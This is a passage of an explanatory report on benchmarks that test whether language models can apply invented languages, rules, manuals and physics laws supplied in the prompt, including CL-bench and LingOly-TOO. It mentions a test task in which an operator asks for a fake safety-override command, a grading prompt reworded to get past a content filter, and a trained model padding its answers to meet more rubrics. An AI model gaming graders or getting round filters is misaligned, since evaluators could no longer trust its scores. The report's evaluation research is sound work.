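The model has to translate "She likes the horses". With dictionary entries for each word, it can produce *iboboi dotugi boie kripdobo*, but it can't know the plural of *kripdobo*. If the prompt also includes the two phrases about canals, the model can notice that *-dobo* becomes *-doza* and infer *kripdoza*. If the prompt also states that nouns ending in *-dobo* take *-doza* in the plural, the model only has to apply the rule. Under another key, *kripdobo* might be *tmougena*, so knowing the answer to one version would not help with the next.

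Marmonier and colleagues compared these three kinds of prompt. They adapted their grammar excerpts from Wikipedia articles on French and Latin, keeping the translated examples. The prompt with examples contained those same examples without the explanations, so the comparison is a proper ablation of the explanations, unlike the one behind the 0.7-point estimate for Kalamang. Every prompt also included the dictionary entries the model needed, so the explanations could not have helped by supplying vocabulary.

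They tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in December 2024. The table shows how often it correctly translated English phrases and short sentences when told to reason step by step. These translations generally had to match the reference exactly, although a misplaced adjective earned half the credit.

| What the model had to produce | Dictionary only | With examples | With grammar excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
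| Plural noun | 0% | 15% | 66% |
| Plural noun and masculine adjective | 0% | 2.5% | 31% |
| Plural noun and feminine adjective | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Verb | 0% | 6% | 20% |
| Verb and plural noun | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Plural noun and a participle that agrees with it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The explanations clearly helped with the simplest items, but accuracy fell quickly as the number of steps grew. The dictionary lists adjectives in the masculine singular, so a feminine plural requires one more change than a masculine plural. That extra step reduced the score from 31% to 3%. The model failed on the harder items, including nearly all those based on Latin, whatever the prompt contained.

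Translation into English was easier because the model only had to recognise the endings. It translated 68% of the plural nouns correctly with examples and 100% with the grammar excerpt. Across all item types, it averaged 22.8% with examples and 32.4% with the excerpt.

These results are more favourable to grammar explanations than the Kalamang results, probably for two reasons. The model received a short excerpt about the right rules, as in the Zhuang test, and didn't have to search a whole book. The scoring was also stricter about grammar than chrF++, since writing *kripdobo* for *kripdoza* would earn no credit.

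Marmonier and colleagues then trained the model on worked solutions to items based on French, with new keys and reworded grammar excerpts. Its average score for translating such items from English rose from 13% to 88%. When the prompt had examples instead of explanations, it averaged only 2%, so it still depended on the explanations. It did not improve on the items based on Latin, which it had not practised, and its average score for translating those into English fell from 10.3% to 1.3%. The model had apparently learned to apply the kinds of rules that French has, rather than to use any grammar it was given.

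Current models may score higher on hard items than GPT-4o-mini, which was a small model even in 2024. A stronger model might also recognize the cipher and translate from its knowledge of French. Marmonier and colleagues found that GPT-4o, o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro could not do this, but they don't rule it out for later models.

### Invented but half familiar

An invented language can still resemble languages that a model has learned. The ciphered languages have new words but keep most of the grammar of French or Latin. For some items, Marmonier and colleagues also reversed the letters in each sentence, which turns suffixes into prefixes and reverses the word order. In Camlang, 42 dictionary entries are recognisable borrowings, such as *rajdiw*, "radio". Its grammar is also fairly close to that of Turkish, with a match on 63% of the 133 grammatical features that Liu and colleagues compared,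 against 44% for English.

In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (Taguchi and Sproat, 2025), models designed languages to a given specification and handled grammatical patterns that are common among the world's languages more easily than rare ones. A low score on an invented language may therefore depend partly on how unusual its grammar is.

*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much familiar vocabulary helps, using translated sentences from 21 existing constructed languages, including Esperanto and Klingon. Sixteen borrow their vocabulary from natural languages. In Interlingua, for example, "human beings are born free" is *esseres human nasce libere*, which many English speakers could partly guess. The other five have vocabularies made from scratch. In one of them, Kotava, the equivalent sentence starts with *Kot ayik sokoblir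 nuyaf*, which gives a reader no clues to its meaning.

The ten open-weight models averaged 35.2 on chrF++ when translating languages with borrowed words into English, and 14.5 for languages with made-up words. When translating from English, they averaged 21.3 and 9.2, respectively. Jeong and colleagues then added vocabulary to the prompt and measured how much the scores for translating into English rose.

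| Model | Vocabulary made from scratch | Vocabulary borrowed from natural languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +9.8 | +5.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B | +8.2 | +6.2 |

The supplied vocabulary helped more when the words were made up than when they were borrowed, probably because the models could already guess many of the borrowed words. But the difference is small for OLMo-2-13B, and only five languages have made-up vocabularies, one of which has just 223 sentences in the collection. Software also chose the vocabulary entries by finding the closest spelling to each word in the sentence, so some entries were for the wrong word.

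A word's origin seems to matter less than how recognisable it is. Volapük, a language from the 1880s, took its vocabulary from natural languages but changed the words heavily, and models scored much lower on it than on most similar languages.

These languages are published, so the models may also have learned some of them directly. Jeong and colleagues estimated this by searching OLMo-2's training data for short sequences of text from each language. Languages that appeared more often had higher translation scores, but only among those with borrowed rather than made-up vocabularies.

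They also found that training Qwen3.5-9B on only about a million tokens of translated sentences raised its score for translating English into Quenya, one of Tolkien's Elvish languages, from 8.6 to 68.3. If a similar amount of text in a constructed test language leaked into a model's training data, the language would no longer be unfamiliar and would be of little use for testing.

### Linguistics puzzles in disguise

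Camlang and the ciphered languages come with stated rules. In linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school students, contestants must infer the rules from examples. A typical puzzle gives some words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and asks for new translations. But some puzzles use languages that models can already translate, and a model that can translate Welsh, for instance, can solve a Welsh puzzle without working out anything from the examples.

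In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) took 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad and changed the spelling of the language in each one. They could not swap letters freely, because a puzzle often depends on how sounds are related. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* but *-suz* after *o* or *u*. If *e* and *i* received unrelated replacements, a solver could no longer see the pattern, so specialists wrote rules for each puzzle that keep such groups together. They removed the names of the languages but kept personal names and any borrowed words that a solver might need.

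The test has 6,995 questions, with up to six disguised versions of each puzzle. The best models answered about 59% of the original questions correctly. GPT-5 scored highest on the disguised ones, at 48%. Its score ranged from 81% on the easiest puzzles to about 31% on the hardest.

This drop of about 11 percentage points suggests that models were partly relying on what they knew about the languages. When Khouja and colleagues removed essential information from the prompt, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, sometimes by translating directly into Welsh, but only 2% of the disguised ones. Scores also tended to drop more on puzzles in widely spoken languages, including by 59 points on one Japanese and one Finnish puzzle. The drop was similar on five puzzles that had not yet been published, so remembering the answers can't explain the whole drop.

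However, disguised words may be harder to work with. To measure this, Khouja and colleagues tested 172 people on six of the easier puzzles, randomly assigning them the original or a disguised version. The disguise lowered people's scores by 5.7 percentage points. On the same puzzles, the average model lost 8.6 points, while reasoning models lost 5.8. For reasoning models, the awkward spelling alone could explain the drop on these six puzzles. This may not be true of the harder puzzles, where the size of the drop was more clearly linked to how widely spoken the language was.

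Unusual spellings can also cause trouble because models process text in fragments and may split unfamiliar words badly. Khouja and colleagues found that forcing one model to read the words letter by letter did not improve its score. But that model answered fewer than 9% of the original questions correctly, so this is weak evidence about stronger models.

Each disguised version of a question requires the same steps, so comparing results across versions can also show how reliable a model is. When Khouja and colleagues counted only the worst result across the versions of each question, GPT-5's score fell to 29%. Taking the worst of several attempts would lower any score that involves some luck, but the drop was large enough to suggest that GPT-5 often solved a puzzle in one spelling and failed it in another.

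Part of the difficulty is finding the rules. In a small trial with two puzzles and four models, Khouja and colleagues added written guidance on how to reach the solution. The average score on the disguised versions rose from 66% to 76%.

The trial with 172 people compared the two spellings and was not designed to rank people against models. *Think Fast* (2026) gauges the puzzles' difficulty using estimates from four medallists of the International Linguistics Olympiad, who estimated that a puzzle takes about 8 minutes at the easiest level and 75 minutes at the hardest.

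### Generating new languages

A team of linguistics students needed three rounds of revision to make Camlang, which is a lot of work to repeat each time a test leaks. A language model could do most of that work. In *ConlangCrafter*, Alper, Yanuka and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a model designs a language's sounds, then its grammar and vocabulary, and finally translates sentences into it.

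Models tend to produce similar languages when they choose the features themselves. To prevent this, the system has the model list ten features with five options each, such as possible word orders, and a random number generator chooses among the options. The model then checks its description of the language for contradictions and corrects them. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, pairs of languages made this way differed on average in 58% of the 16 basic features that Alper and colleagues compared, up from 26% when the model wrote everything in response to a single prompt.

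The languages are not yet reliable enough to use in a test without checking. Alper and colleagues had the system translate ten sentences into each language and used another model, o3, to judge whether the translations followed the language's rules. In the best setting, only 54% did. If a tester used such translations as the answer key, a model that applied the rules correctly would often be marked wrong. Two doctoral students in linguistics spent a total of about 35 hours reviewing 20 languages with ten sentences each. Their judgements agreed only moderately with o3's.

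## Applying invented laws, rules and manuals

A grammar book is only one of the rule systems that a tester can put in a prompt. CL-bench, which researchers at Fudan University and the Chinese technology company Tencent published in February 2026, covers many others, including the laws of a fictional country, the rules of a new game and the manual for a new product. (Continual Learning Bench, which also goes by the name CL-Bench, is a different test.)

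The test by Dou and colleagues has 1,899 tasks based on 500 bodies of supplied material, which they call contexts. Experts invented some of the contexts, such as a programming language with its own syntax, and made others by altering historical events or scientific definitions. They took the rest from niche or very recent sources, such as the manuals of newly released products. Experts spent an average of about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. About half the tasks build on the solution to an earlier task about the same context.

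### A drone manual, from prompt to grade

One context is the documentation for SkyNet Logistics, a drone delivery system. It lists the commands for navigation, cargo and safety. The prompt also tells the model to turn an operator's requests into pseudocode, a simplified form of program code, using only the documented commands, and to explain its choices. The model must refuse unsafe requests and offer safe alternatives.

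In the task, an operator wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous goods to Sector 4 in gusting wind. The operator tells the model to bypass the safety checks with `force_launch_override()`, a command that does not exist in the documentation. The model has to notice this and refuse, then write out a delivery that follows the rules. A correct answer includes the compulsory call to `Safety_request_airspace()` and names the right drone and destination.

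Gemini 3 Pro refused to use the nonexistent command, but its safe alternative did not request airspace and left out the drone's number and the destination. The answer met two of the four rubrics (yes-or-no grading criteria) that experts had written for the task. CL-bench counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every rubric, so Gemini received no credit for its correct refusal.

Like the question about posting a letter to a northern village on a market day, this task requires the model to combine several stated rules. Gemini could evidently use the documentation to recognise a false command, but it failed to gather everything else the delivery required.

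### Scores in February 2026 and since

Dou and colleagues reported that ten models from 2025 solved an average of 17.2% of tasks over three runs each. GPT-5.1 solved 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%. Dou and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2 failed, it often lost track of cause and effect in long material and broke constraints stated in the material.

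| Category | Examples of supplied material | Tasks | Solved by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Fictional legal systems, new financial instruments | 663 | 25.3% |
| Rule systems | New games, programming languages, technical standards | 566 | 23.7% |
| Procedures | Product manuals, workflows | 471 | 23.8% |
| Data and simulations | Experimental records, virtual environments | 199 | 18.1% |

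Scores vary more within these categories than between most of them. In the rule systems category, every model solved more than 29% of the tasks about laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Most models solved less than 15% of the tasks about invented mathematical systems, which are in the same category.

The specialist knowledge tasks also include giving legal advice. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max scored over 25 percentage points lower on these than on the tasks that use regulations. Dou and colleagues explain that the regulations resemble a reference manual, in which the model finds the right provision and applies it. To give advice, the model has to work out who the relevant parties are, weigh the evidence and argue from legal principles. Both kinds of task use unfamiliar law, so the gap suggests that performance depends a good deal on what the model has to do with the material,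 and not only on how new the material is.

Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its solving rate only slightly, from 21.2% at the lowest reasoning effort to 23.7% at the highest. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gained 5.7 points from reasoning, while GPT-5.2 gained little or nothing on several kinds of task.

The February scores are out of date. *Learning to Learn from Context*, from September 2026, gives results for newer models. Models from three of the developers in the original comparison scored about 10 points higher than before.

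| Developer | Score in the February 2026 paper | Score in the September 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | HY 2.0: 17.2% | Hy4-preview: 27.6% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2: 17.6% | Kimi K3: 27.0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 Max: 14.1% | Qwen3.8-2.4T: 23.9% |

The newer comparison includes no GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so it doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would perform. It also used a slightly altered grading prompt, because OpenAI's content filter blocked the original. Dou and colleagues point out that HY 2.0 could not have trained on the tasks, because they finished CL-bench after its release. Models released after the tasks went online could have trained on them, although nothing suggests that they did.

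### How the grading lowers the score

Tasks have 16.6 rubrics on average, and one has 114. Meeting all of a task's rubrics is much harder than meeting most of them. For example, if a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 17 rubrics, its chance of meeting all 17 is 0.95^17, or about 42%.

| Chance of meeting each rubric | Chance of meeting all 17 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 84% |
| 95% | 42% |
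| 90% | 17% |
| 76% | 1% |

A model that met 90% of the rubrics would therefore solve about 17% of the tasks, which is close to the average of the ten models. This calculation assumes that a model that fails one rubric is no more likely to fail the others. In practice, a model that misunderstands the material will probably fail many rubrics on the same task.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1, at medium reasoning effort, met 76.0% of the rubrics and solved 22.6% of the tasks. If failures on different rubrics were independent, it would have solved about 1%. The failures must therefore be concentrated in some of the answers, leaving others with none. Tasks also differ in their number of rubrics, and an answer is more likely to meet all of them when there are few.

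Zhong and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that most of the failures are near misses. GPT-5.1 failed about 1,470 tasks and missed exactly one rubric in 281 of them, or 19%. It met 76% of all rubrics, so its failed answers must have missed roughly 30% of theirs, or about five rubrics on an average task.

*ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted the rubrics missed by a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. The model solved 9.6% of the tasks, and 48.3% of its failed answers missed three rubrics or fewer. Three rubrics can still be most of a task when there are only four, as in the drone example.

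A model with a low solving rate may therefore still have done much of the work correctly. Whether the strict standard is reasonable depends on the use. An operator could not fly a delivery without permission to enter the airspace, however good the rest of the plan was, but someone who wanted a summary of the documentation could accept one omission.

### What the rubrics test

The solving rate would be a poor measure of reasoning if most of the rubrics concerned presentation. To check this, Zhong and colleagues sorted 31,592 rubrics into two groups. Content rubrics depend on which facts or conclusions an answer states. Specification rubrics depend on whether the answer follows the supplied material's rules for form, procedure, checks or required actions. GPT-5.1 and a simple rule-based program each classified the rubrics, and a classification counted only when the two matched. This process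 classified 55.4% as specification and 22.6% as content. The rest had conflicting or missing classifications. Three annotators with doctoral-level training checked a sample of 300 and agreed with over 90% of the clear classifications.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate a specification rubric with a task in which a model must record anomalies in a stream of events. The supplied rules require the record to contain the exact words `Sequence_Gap_Warning` if a reserved event number is missing. A model that detects the gap but describes it in different words fails the task.

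Many specification rubrics test more than presentation. The largest type, 43% of them, covers checks and unusual cases, such as what to do when a number is missing. To meet these, a model often has to recognise that a conditional rule applies, which is part of reasoning from supplied material. The types most clearly about presentation, which cover answer structure, exact phrases, and role or tone, together make up about 8% of all the rubrics.

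But 8% is still more than one rubric per task on average, and GPT-5.1 failed about a quarter of them. With all-or-nothing grading, an answer with a correct solution can fail because of a presentation mistake. Dou and colleagues found such cases when they read 16 answers. In one, GPT-5.2 calculated the correct angle for a particle's path but failed because it did not state its units or explain an assumption. They also found that a model could follow the formatting rules and get the substance wrong.

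The rubrics rarely seem to test requirements that a model could not have known about, which would be unfair. Zhong and colleagues traced 95.5% of the specification rubrics to something in the prompt and found that only 0.4% had no basis there. The difficulty is that the requirements are scattered. Only 23.3% could be inferred from the user's request alone, while the others depended on rules elsewhere in the material.

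### Listing the requirements first

If models fail because they overlook scattered requirements, collecting the requirements before answering should help. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the material and write a checklist of everything a valid answer must do, without seeing the rubrics. It then drafted an answer, compared it with the checklist and fixed any faults. This raised its solving rate from 22.6% to 28.1%.

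The improvement depended on the content of the checklist. A general instruction to criticise and revise the answer brought no gain with the same amount of computation, and shuffled checklists gave worse results than no checklist. Zhong and colleagues also tried twelve existing methods, several of which search the material for relevant passages. None gained more than one point, which suggests that a search based on the question tends to miss rules that the question doesn't mention.

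The checklists covered 94.4% of the specification rubrics, so GPT-5.1 could find nearly all of these requirements when told to look for them. Even with the checklist, it failed at least 14% of the rubrics of every specification type and did not solve 72% of the tasks. Overlooking requirements explains only part of the low score, because the model also has trouble meeting requirements it has already written down.

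*From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses more elaborate preparation. One copy of a model reads the material and writes practice tasks with rubrics. A second copy attempts them, and GPT-5.1 grades the attempts. Further copies study the failures and write notes on the rules and procedures that the second copy missed, while the practice tasks become harder. After five rounds, the system picks the set of notes that works best on both easy and hard practice tasks and adds it to the prompt for the real tasks.

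The notes raised GPT-5.1's solving rate from 21.1% to 25.8%, and the older GPT-4.1's from 11.1% to 16.5%. Notes that GPT-5.1 wrote after a single reading, without practice, raised its score only to 22.1%. All the information in the notes came from material the model already had, so the gain must come from selecting it and putting it in a more usable form. Rewriting grammar rules as code produced a similar result in the Zhuang experiment.

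GPT-4.1 did almost as well with notes written by GPT-5.1 (16.1%) as with its own, but GPT-5.1 gained only 2 points from GPT-4.1's notes. The quality of the notes evidently matters. A CL-bench score from a single direct prompt can also understate how well a model does with more help.

### Types of error and the length of the material

Dou and colleagues also sorted the failed answers by type of error. An answer could have more than one type, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

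| Model | Ignored the material | Misused the material | Wrong format | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% | 1.5% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 66.3% | 63.0% | 45.8% | 0.3% |

Models with higher solving rates generally ignored less of the material, but they misused it about as often as weaker models did. This fits the checklist experiment, in which models sometimes found a rule but did not follow it.

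Because an answer can contain more than one type of error, these figures don't show how many answers failed because of one type alone. For example, formatting errors appeared in 35% of the tasks GPT-5.1 failed, but better formatting alone would not have fixed all of them, because many of those answers also ignored or misused the material.

Models did much worse with long contexts. Most solved about 25% to 35% of the tasks when the context had fewer than 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% when it had more than 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest contexts, solving 16.2% of the tasks. Extra reasoning helped more with long contexts than with short ones.

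It is unclear how much of this decline comes from length itself, because longer documents usually contain more rules and exceptions, and the data and simulation tasks, which models find hardest, have the longest prompts. *CL-bench Life* (2026), another benchmark by the same team, gives some reason to doubt that length is decisive. Its 405 tasks use everyday material, such as group chats, personal notes and exercise records. The contexts average 19,400 tokens, nearly twice as long as CL-bench's prompts, but the solving rate was not strongly related to length. The best of ten models, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the tasks. In the group chats, models often confused who had said what, which can happen in a fairly short conversation.

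Shorter material helps a tester check whether a model can apply an unfamiliar rule, separately from whether it can keep track of many rules. KOR-Bench, for example, supplies new rules for short puzzles. A failure on these puzzles is easier to interpret because the model has little text to search, but the puzzles resemble real manuals and legal codes less closely than longer material does.

### The grader and the missing human comparison

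GPT-5.1 graded all the answers in the original study, including its own. To check whether this biased the grades, Dou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max grade answers too, and both agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time. People then reviewed GPT-5.1's grading of 100 answers and judged over 90% of the grades accurate.

These checks make a large bias towards its own answers unlikely, but 90% agreement is less precise than it sounds because most answers fail, so graders will often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed a random 20% of answers would agree on 68% of them. All-or-nothing grading also magnifies small mistakes. If a grader wrongly and independently rejected 1% of the rubrics that an answer met, it would fail about 16% of perfect answers to tasks with 17 rubrics. A lenient grader would make the opposite error, passing answers that had missed a requirement.

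Jin and colleagues tried to make the grading more consistent by having their grader judge each rubric separately, three times, and take the majority verdict, rather than judge all the rubrics for an answer at once. When they graded the same answers again, the results matched for about 92% of the rubrics and 97% of the tasks. The figure for tasks is high partly because their models failed around 90% of them. Repeated grading also measures only consistency, so the grader may still make the same mistake each time.

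Differences of a point or two between models therefore mean little. Larger differences, such as the improvement of about 10 points between February and September, are harder to attribute to the grader.

Nobody has measured how well people do on CL-bench. Dou and colleagues explain that the experts who wrote the material could not be fair test subjects, while other people might lack the background to understand it. They suggest giving newcomers a fixed amount of time to study the material. Without such a comparison, no one can say whether 23.7% is low for a reader who starts with no knowledge of the subject. Even a careful person might miss one requirement out of 17. Just one successful learner, as in the Camlang study, would show that the supplied material is sufficient.

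### Public documents and fictional ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes benchmark results, describes the knowledge in CL-bench as deliberately absent from the models' training. A rough, unofficial count in *Learning to Learn from Context* gives reason to qualify this. It lists 277 contexts as public documents, 184 as fictional, 36 as altered public documents and 3 as unclear.

One rubric that Dou and colleagues quote as an example requires the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*, as given in one of the supplied sources. The film is well known, although the exact figures may not be, and training could have given a model a good deal of information about such a subject before the prompt supplies any.

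The fictional contexts have more tasks each, so they make up a larger share of the overall score than of the contexts. The researchers counted 836 tasks on public documents and 1,063 on fictional or unclear material. Their model did better on the fictional tasks even before any extra training, so those tasks do not lower the average.

### Training on altered documents

The same researchers wanted to train a model to use supplied material, but a model that remembers a public document can answer questions about it without reading it. They therefore had another model, GLM-5.2, rewrite 3,515 public documents, including technical standards, company filings and court opinions. It changed names and numbers, renumbered sections and shuffled lists. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly from memory, but scored almost zero on questions about the rewritten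 version when it wasn't given the document.

GLM-5.2 then wrote questions about each altered document, with at least seven rubrics per question. A teacher model, usually Qwen3.8-2.4T, answered every question twice, once with the document and once without it. The researchers kept a question only if the teacher met at least 60% of the rubrics with the document and at most 30% without it, and the difference was at least 40 percentage points. About a third of the questions failed this filter at first, and the system rewrote them and tried again. The final collection had 9,625 questions, none written by a person.

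The researchers used the collection to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate the teacher's reasoning and answers. They then had it generate its own answers and gave each one a reward equal to the share of rubrics it met.

| Stage | Fictional or unclear material | Public documents | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.5% | 9.0% | 13.7% |
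| After imitation | 31.1% | 12.2% | 22.8% |
| After imitation and rewards | 32.9% | 14.1% | 24.6% |

The trained model slightly outperformed its far larger teacher, which scored 23.9%. It improved most on the fictional material, even though it had practised on altered versions of real documents. For this test, a standard with new names and numbers is perhaps closer to an invented one than to the original.

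The improvement did not come from added knowledge, since the model scored 20.9 before training and 20.4 afterwards on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. It already had enough stored knowledge to solve many more of the tasks, but needed training in using what the prompt supplied. A low CL-bench score is therefore poor evidence of a lasting limit, because someone with suitable documents and a strong teacher model can raise it considerably without having experts write the examples.

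It is less clear which skill the model acquired. It also improved on some tests that look quite different from CL-bench. After imitation, its score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples, rose from 47.4 to 63.8. This suggests that its reasoning improved for more than documents. But the model was also copying the reasoning of a much stronger one, which might have helped with the puzzles whatever the practice questions were about.

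Another part of the gain probably comes from learning to satisfy detailed instructions. The practice questions covered 16 of CL-bench's 18 subcategories, and their rubrics covered format and role as well as content. The grader that set the rewards used CL-bench's grading prompt. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the score rose from 57.7 to 71.7 after imitation. Following detailed instructions is a useful skill that CL-bench is partly meant to measure, but a model can improve at it without getting better at working out what unfamiliar rules imply.

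The rewards also lengthened the model's typical answer from about 1,500 tokens to 2,600, and the model failed slightly more of the rubrics that forbid made-up information. The researchers think it had learned to include more content to meet more rubrics. At the same stage, its CL-bench score rose, but its ARC-AGI-1 score fell back to 51.8.

Results on CL-bench Life, which uses everyday material, support the same conclusion. With Qwen3.8-2.4T as the teacher, the rewards raised the CL-bench Life score from 12.6% to 13.8%. With GLM-5.2 as the teacher, they raised the CL-bench score from 19.8% to 24.5%, but the CL-bench Life score fell from 10.4% to 9.1%. That drop amounts to about five tasks and could be chance. Still, a general improvement in using supplied material should have raised both scores, and with GLM-5.2 as the teacher, only the CL-bench score rose.

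## Reasoning about invented experiments and altered science

Scientific questions involve measurements and judgements about evidence as well as rules, and a tester can invent a small piece of science to see how a model handles each of them. Suppose the prompt contains these notes on an extract from an invented moss, which bleaches a pigment:

- At 20 degrees, the extract bleaches 4 units of pigment a minute.
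- The rate doubles with each 10 degrees up to 40 and halves with each 10 degrees above that.
- A copper salt halves the rate.

Under the stated rules, the correct rate at 40 degrees with the copper salt is 8, because the rate doubles twice between 20 and 40 degrees, from 4 to 16, and the copper halves it. The correct rate at 50 degrees without copper is also 8, because the rate halves once from its peak of 16. A model could give the right number for the wrong reason, so a careful tester would also ask about 50 degrees with copper, where the answer is 4.

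*Inferring a rule from data.* The tester now adds measurements of the extract mixed with a lichen powder and asks for the rate at 40 degrees with 2 grams of powder.

| Temperature | Powder | Units a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees | none | 4 |
| 20 degrees | 1 gram | 6 |
| 20 degrees | 2 grams | 8 |
| 30 degrees | none | 8 |
| 30 degrees | 1 gram | 10 |

The measurements at 20 degrees fit two rules. Each gram of powder might add 2 units, or half of the rate without powder. At 30 degrees, 1 gram should give 10 units under the first rule and 12 under the second. The last row supports the first rule, so the answer is 16 + 4 = 20 units, not the 32 that the second rule would give.

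A question can test whether a model notices a missing control. In one example, a researcher mixes the pigment, the extract and the juice of an invented fern at 20 degrees. She measures bleaching of 7 units a minute and concludes that the juice makes the extract work faster. The model must say what she forgot to test, which is a tube with the pigment and the juice but no extract. If the juice alone bleaches 3 units a minute, the extract may be working at its usual rate of 4.

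No model can have learned facts about this moss, but the questions require general scientific knowledge. The notes don't state that copper halves the rate at every temperature, or that a rule that holds at 20 and 30 degrees will probably hold at 40, and they don't explain what a control is for. A model could fail the fern question because it never learned about controls, or because it didn't recognize that this experiment needs one.

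### Inferring laws and applying them

Models did worst on CL-bench's fourth category, data and simulations. They solved 11 to 12% of these tasks on average, compared with 17 to 19% in each of the other categories. Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring laws from data is harder for models than applying laws they are given.

The scores within the category make this explanation doubtful. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, more than in any of the three categories that mainly require applying stated rules. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9% of them, more than in any other category. The category's average is low because of its other tasks. GPT-5.1 solved only 16.8% of the tasks with observational data, and most models solved less than 11% of the tasks with simulated environments.

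Experimental data may be easier to interpret because an experimenter can change one thing at a time, while in observational records many things change together. Some of the experimental tasks may also require little inference. In one, a model analyses new measurements of electrons spiralling through a magnetic field, but the physics involved is in textbooks. In the simulation tasks, the model has to work within an environment that the prompt describes, which may involve applying rules as much as discovering them.

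The longer prompts in this category probably explain only part of the difference. Prompts for rule systems are 3,900 tokens longer on average than those for specialist knowledge, yet the models' average scores differ by less than a point. Prompts in this category are only 4,500 tokens longer than those for rule systems, but the average score is almost 6 points lower. Strict grading is an unlikely cause, since tasks in this category have 13.7 rubrics on average, fewer than in any other.

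Dou and colleagues also found that scores in this category varied more between runs, which they take as a sign that models are less stable when they have to discover patterns. But this is by far the smallest category, and scores on fewer tasks would vary more by chance anyway.

A better test would keep the subject the same and change only whether the prompt includes the rule. The ciphered French experiment did this, and GPT-4o-mini performed much better when the rule was explained in the prompt than when the model had to infer it from examples. That result is stronger evidence than CL-bench's category scores that inferring a rule is harder than applying one.

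### Failing to recall a fact and failing to use it

In real science, a model can also fail because it doesn't recall a relevant fact. Using a method they call KRUX, Li and colleagues found that a small model improved more when given facts extracted from the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, than when given extra training in reasoning.

They also gave the facts to models that had received the extra training. The table shows scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, for two small models before and after training on mathematical and scientific reasoning.

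| Model | With facts from its own reasoning | With facts from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, trained in reasoning | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama, trained in reasoning | 39.4% | 54.7% |

The middle column is a check on the method. Qwen scored 35.3% without any added facts, so restating facts from its own reasoning did not help. In the last column, the trained models scored 7 and 11 points higher than the untrained ones with facts from the same source. Training therefore probably improved the models' use of facts. The trained models may also have been better at recalling facts that the prompt left out.

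Even when given DeepSeek-R1's facts, the trained models failed about 45% of the questions, so supplying relevant facts evidently doesn't remove all the difficulty of a science question.

Li and colleagues then tested whether models know facts that they fail to bring up. They trained a copy of Qwen only on mathematics and collected the facts it mentioned while answering MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. They then quizzed both versions on those facts. The original answered 82.5% of the questions correctly and the copy 81.5%, so the training had not taught the copy these facts. But the original scored 63.7% on the benchmark when its prompt included the copy's facts, and 59.0% when it included facts from its own reasoning. The original apparently knew most of the copy's facts but had not brought up the right ones.

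The line between recall and reasoning is blurred here, because deciding which facts matter is part of solving the problem.

Some questions depend much more on reasoning. Li and colleagues selected 1,260 questions from SciReas, their collection of ten science benchmarks. OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini had got each one wrong with little reasoning and right with more. Human reviewers checked a sample and attributed 90% of the wrong answers to insufficient reasoning, not missing knowledge. More reasoning raised GPT-5's score by 12.2 points on these questions and by 3.0 on the whole collection. The selection favours questions on which extra reasoning helps, so these figures don't show how common such questions are in science.

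### Finding the facts by experiment

In the moss example, the prompt supplies the facts. If a tester instead left out the notes and let the model request measurements, the model could also fail by choosing the wrong ones. For example, a model that measured the rate only at 20, 30 and 40 degrees would see it double each time and might predict 64 units a minute at 60 degrees. Its arithmetic would be right, but its measurements would have missed the peak, and the true answer is 4.

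In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of discovery with altered laws of physics. They started with 12 real laws, including Newton's law of gravitation and Hooke's law for springs, and made 108 altered versions by changing operations or numbers in the equations. The real force of gravity, for instance, falls with the square of the distance. If an altered version used the cube, doubling the distance would reduce the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. They also changed the units of the constants so that the units on both sides of each equation still matched.

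A model runs an experiment by choosing inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and receives the simulated result. It can run more experiments before submitting an equation. The answer counts as correct if the equation has the right form, even if the values of its constants are wrong.

Each altered law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the first, the model measures the law's output directly. In the other two, the law is one part of a larger system, and the model has to work backwards from what it can measure. For example, it might observe how an object moves and have to calculate the force. The prompt gives the other equations in the system.

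The table shows the percentage of correct equations for four of the 11 models. "Slightly altered" laws have one or two changes, while "heavily altered" laws have several.

| Model | Slightly altered, measured directly | Heavily altered, measured directly | Slightly altered, complex system | Heavily altered, complex system | All tasks |
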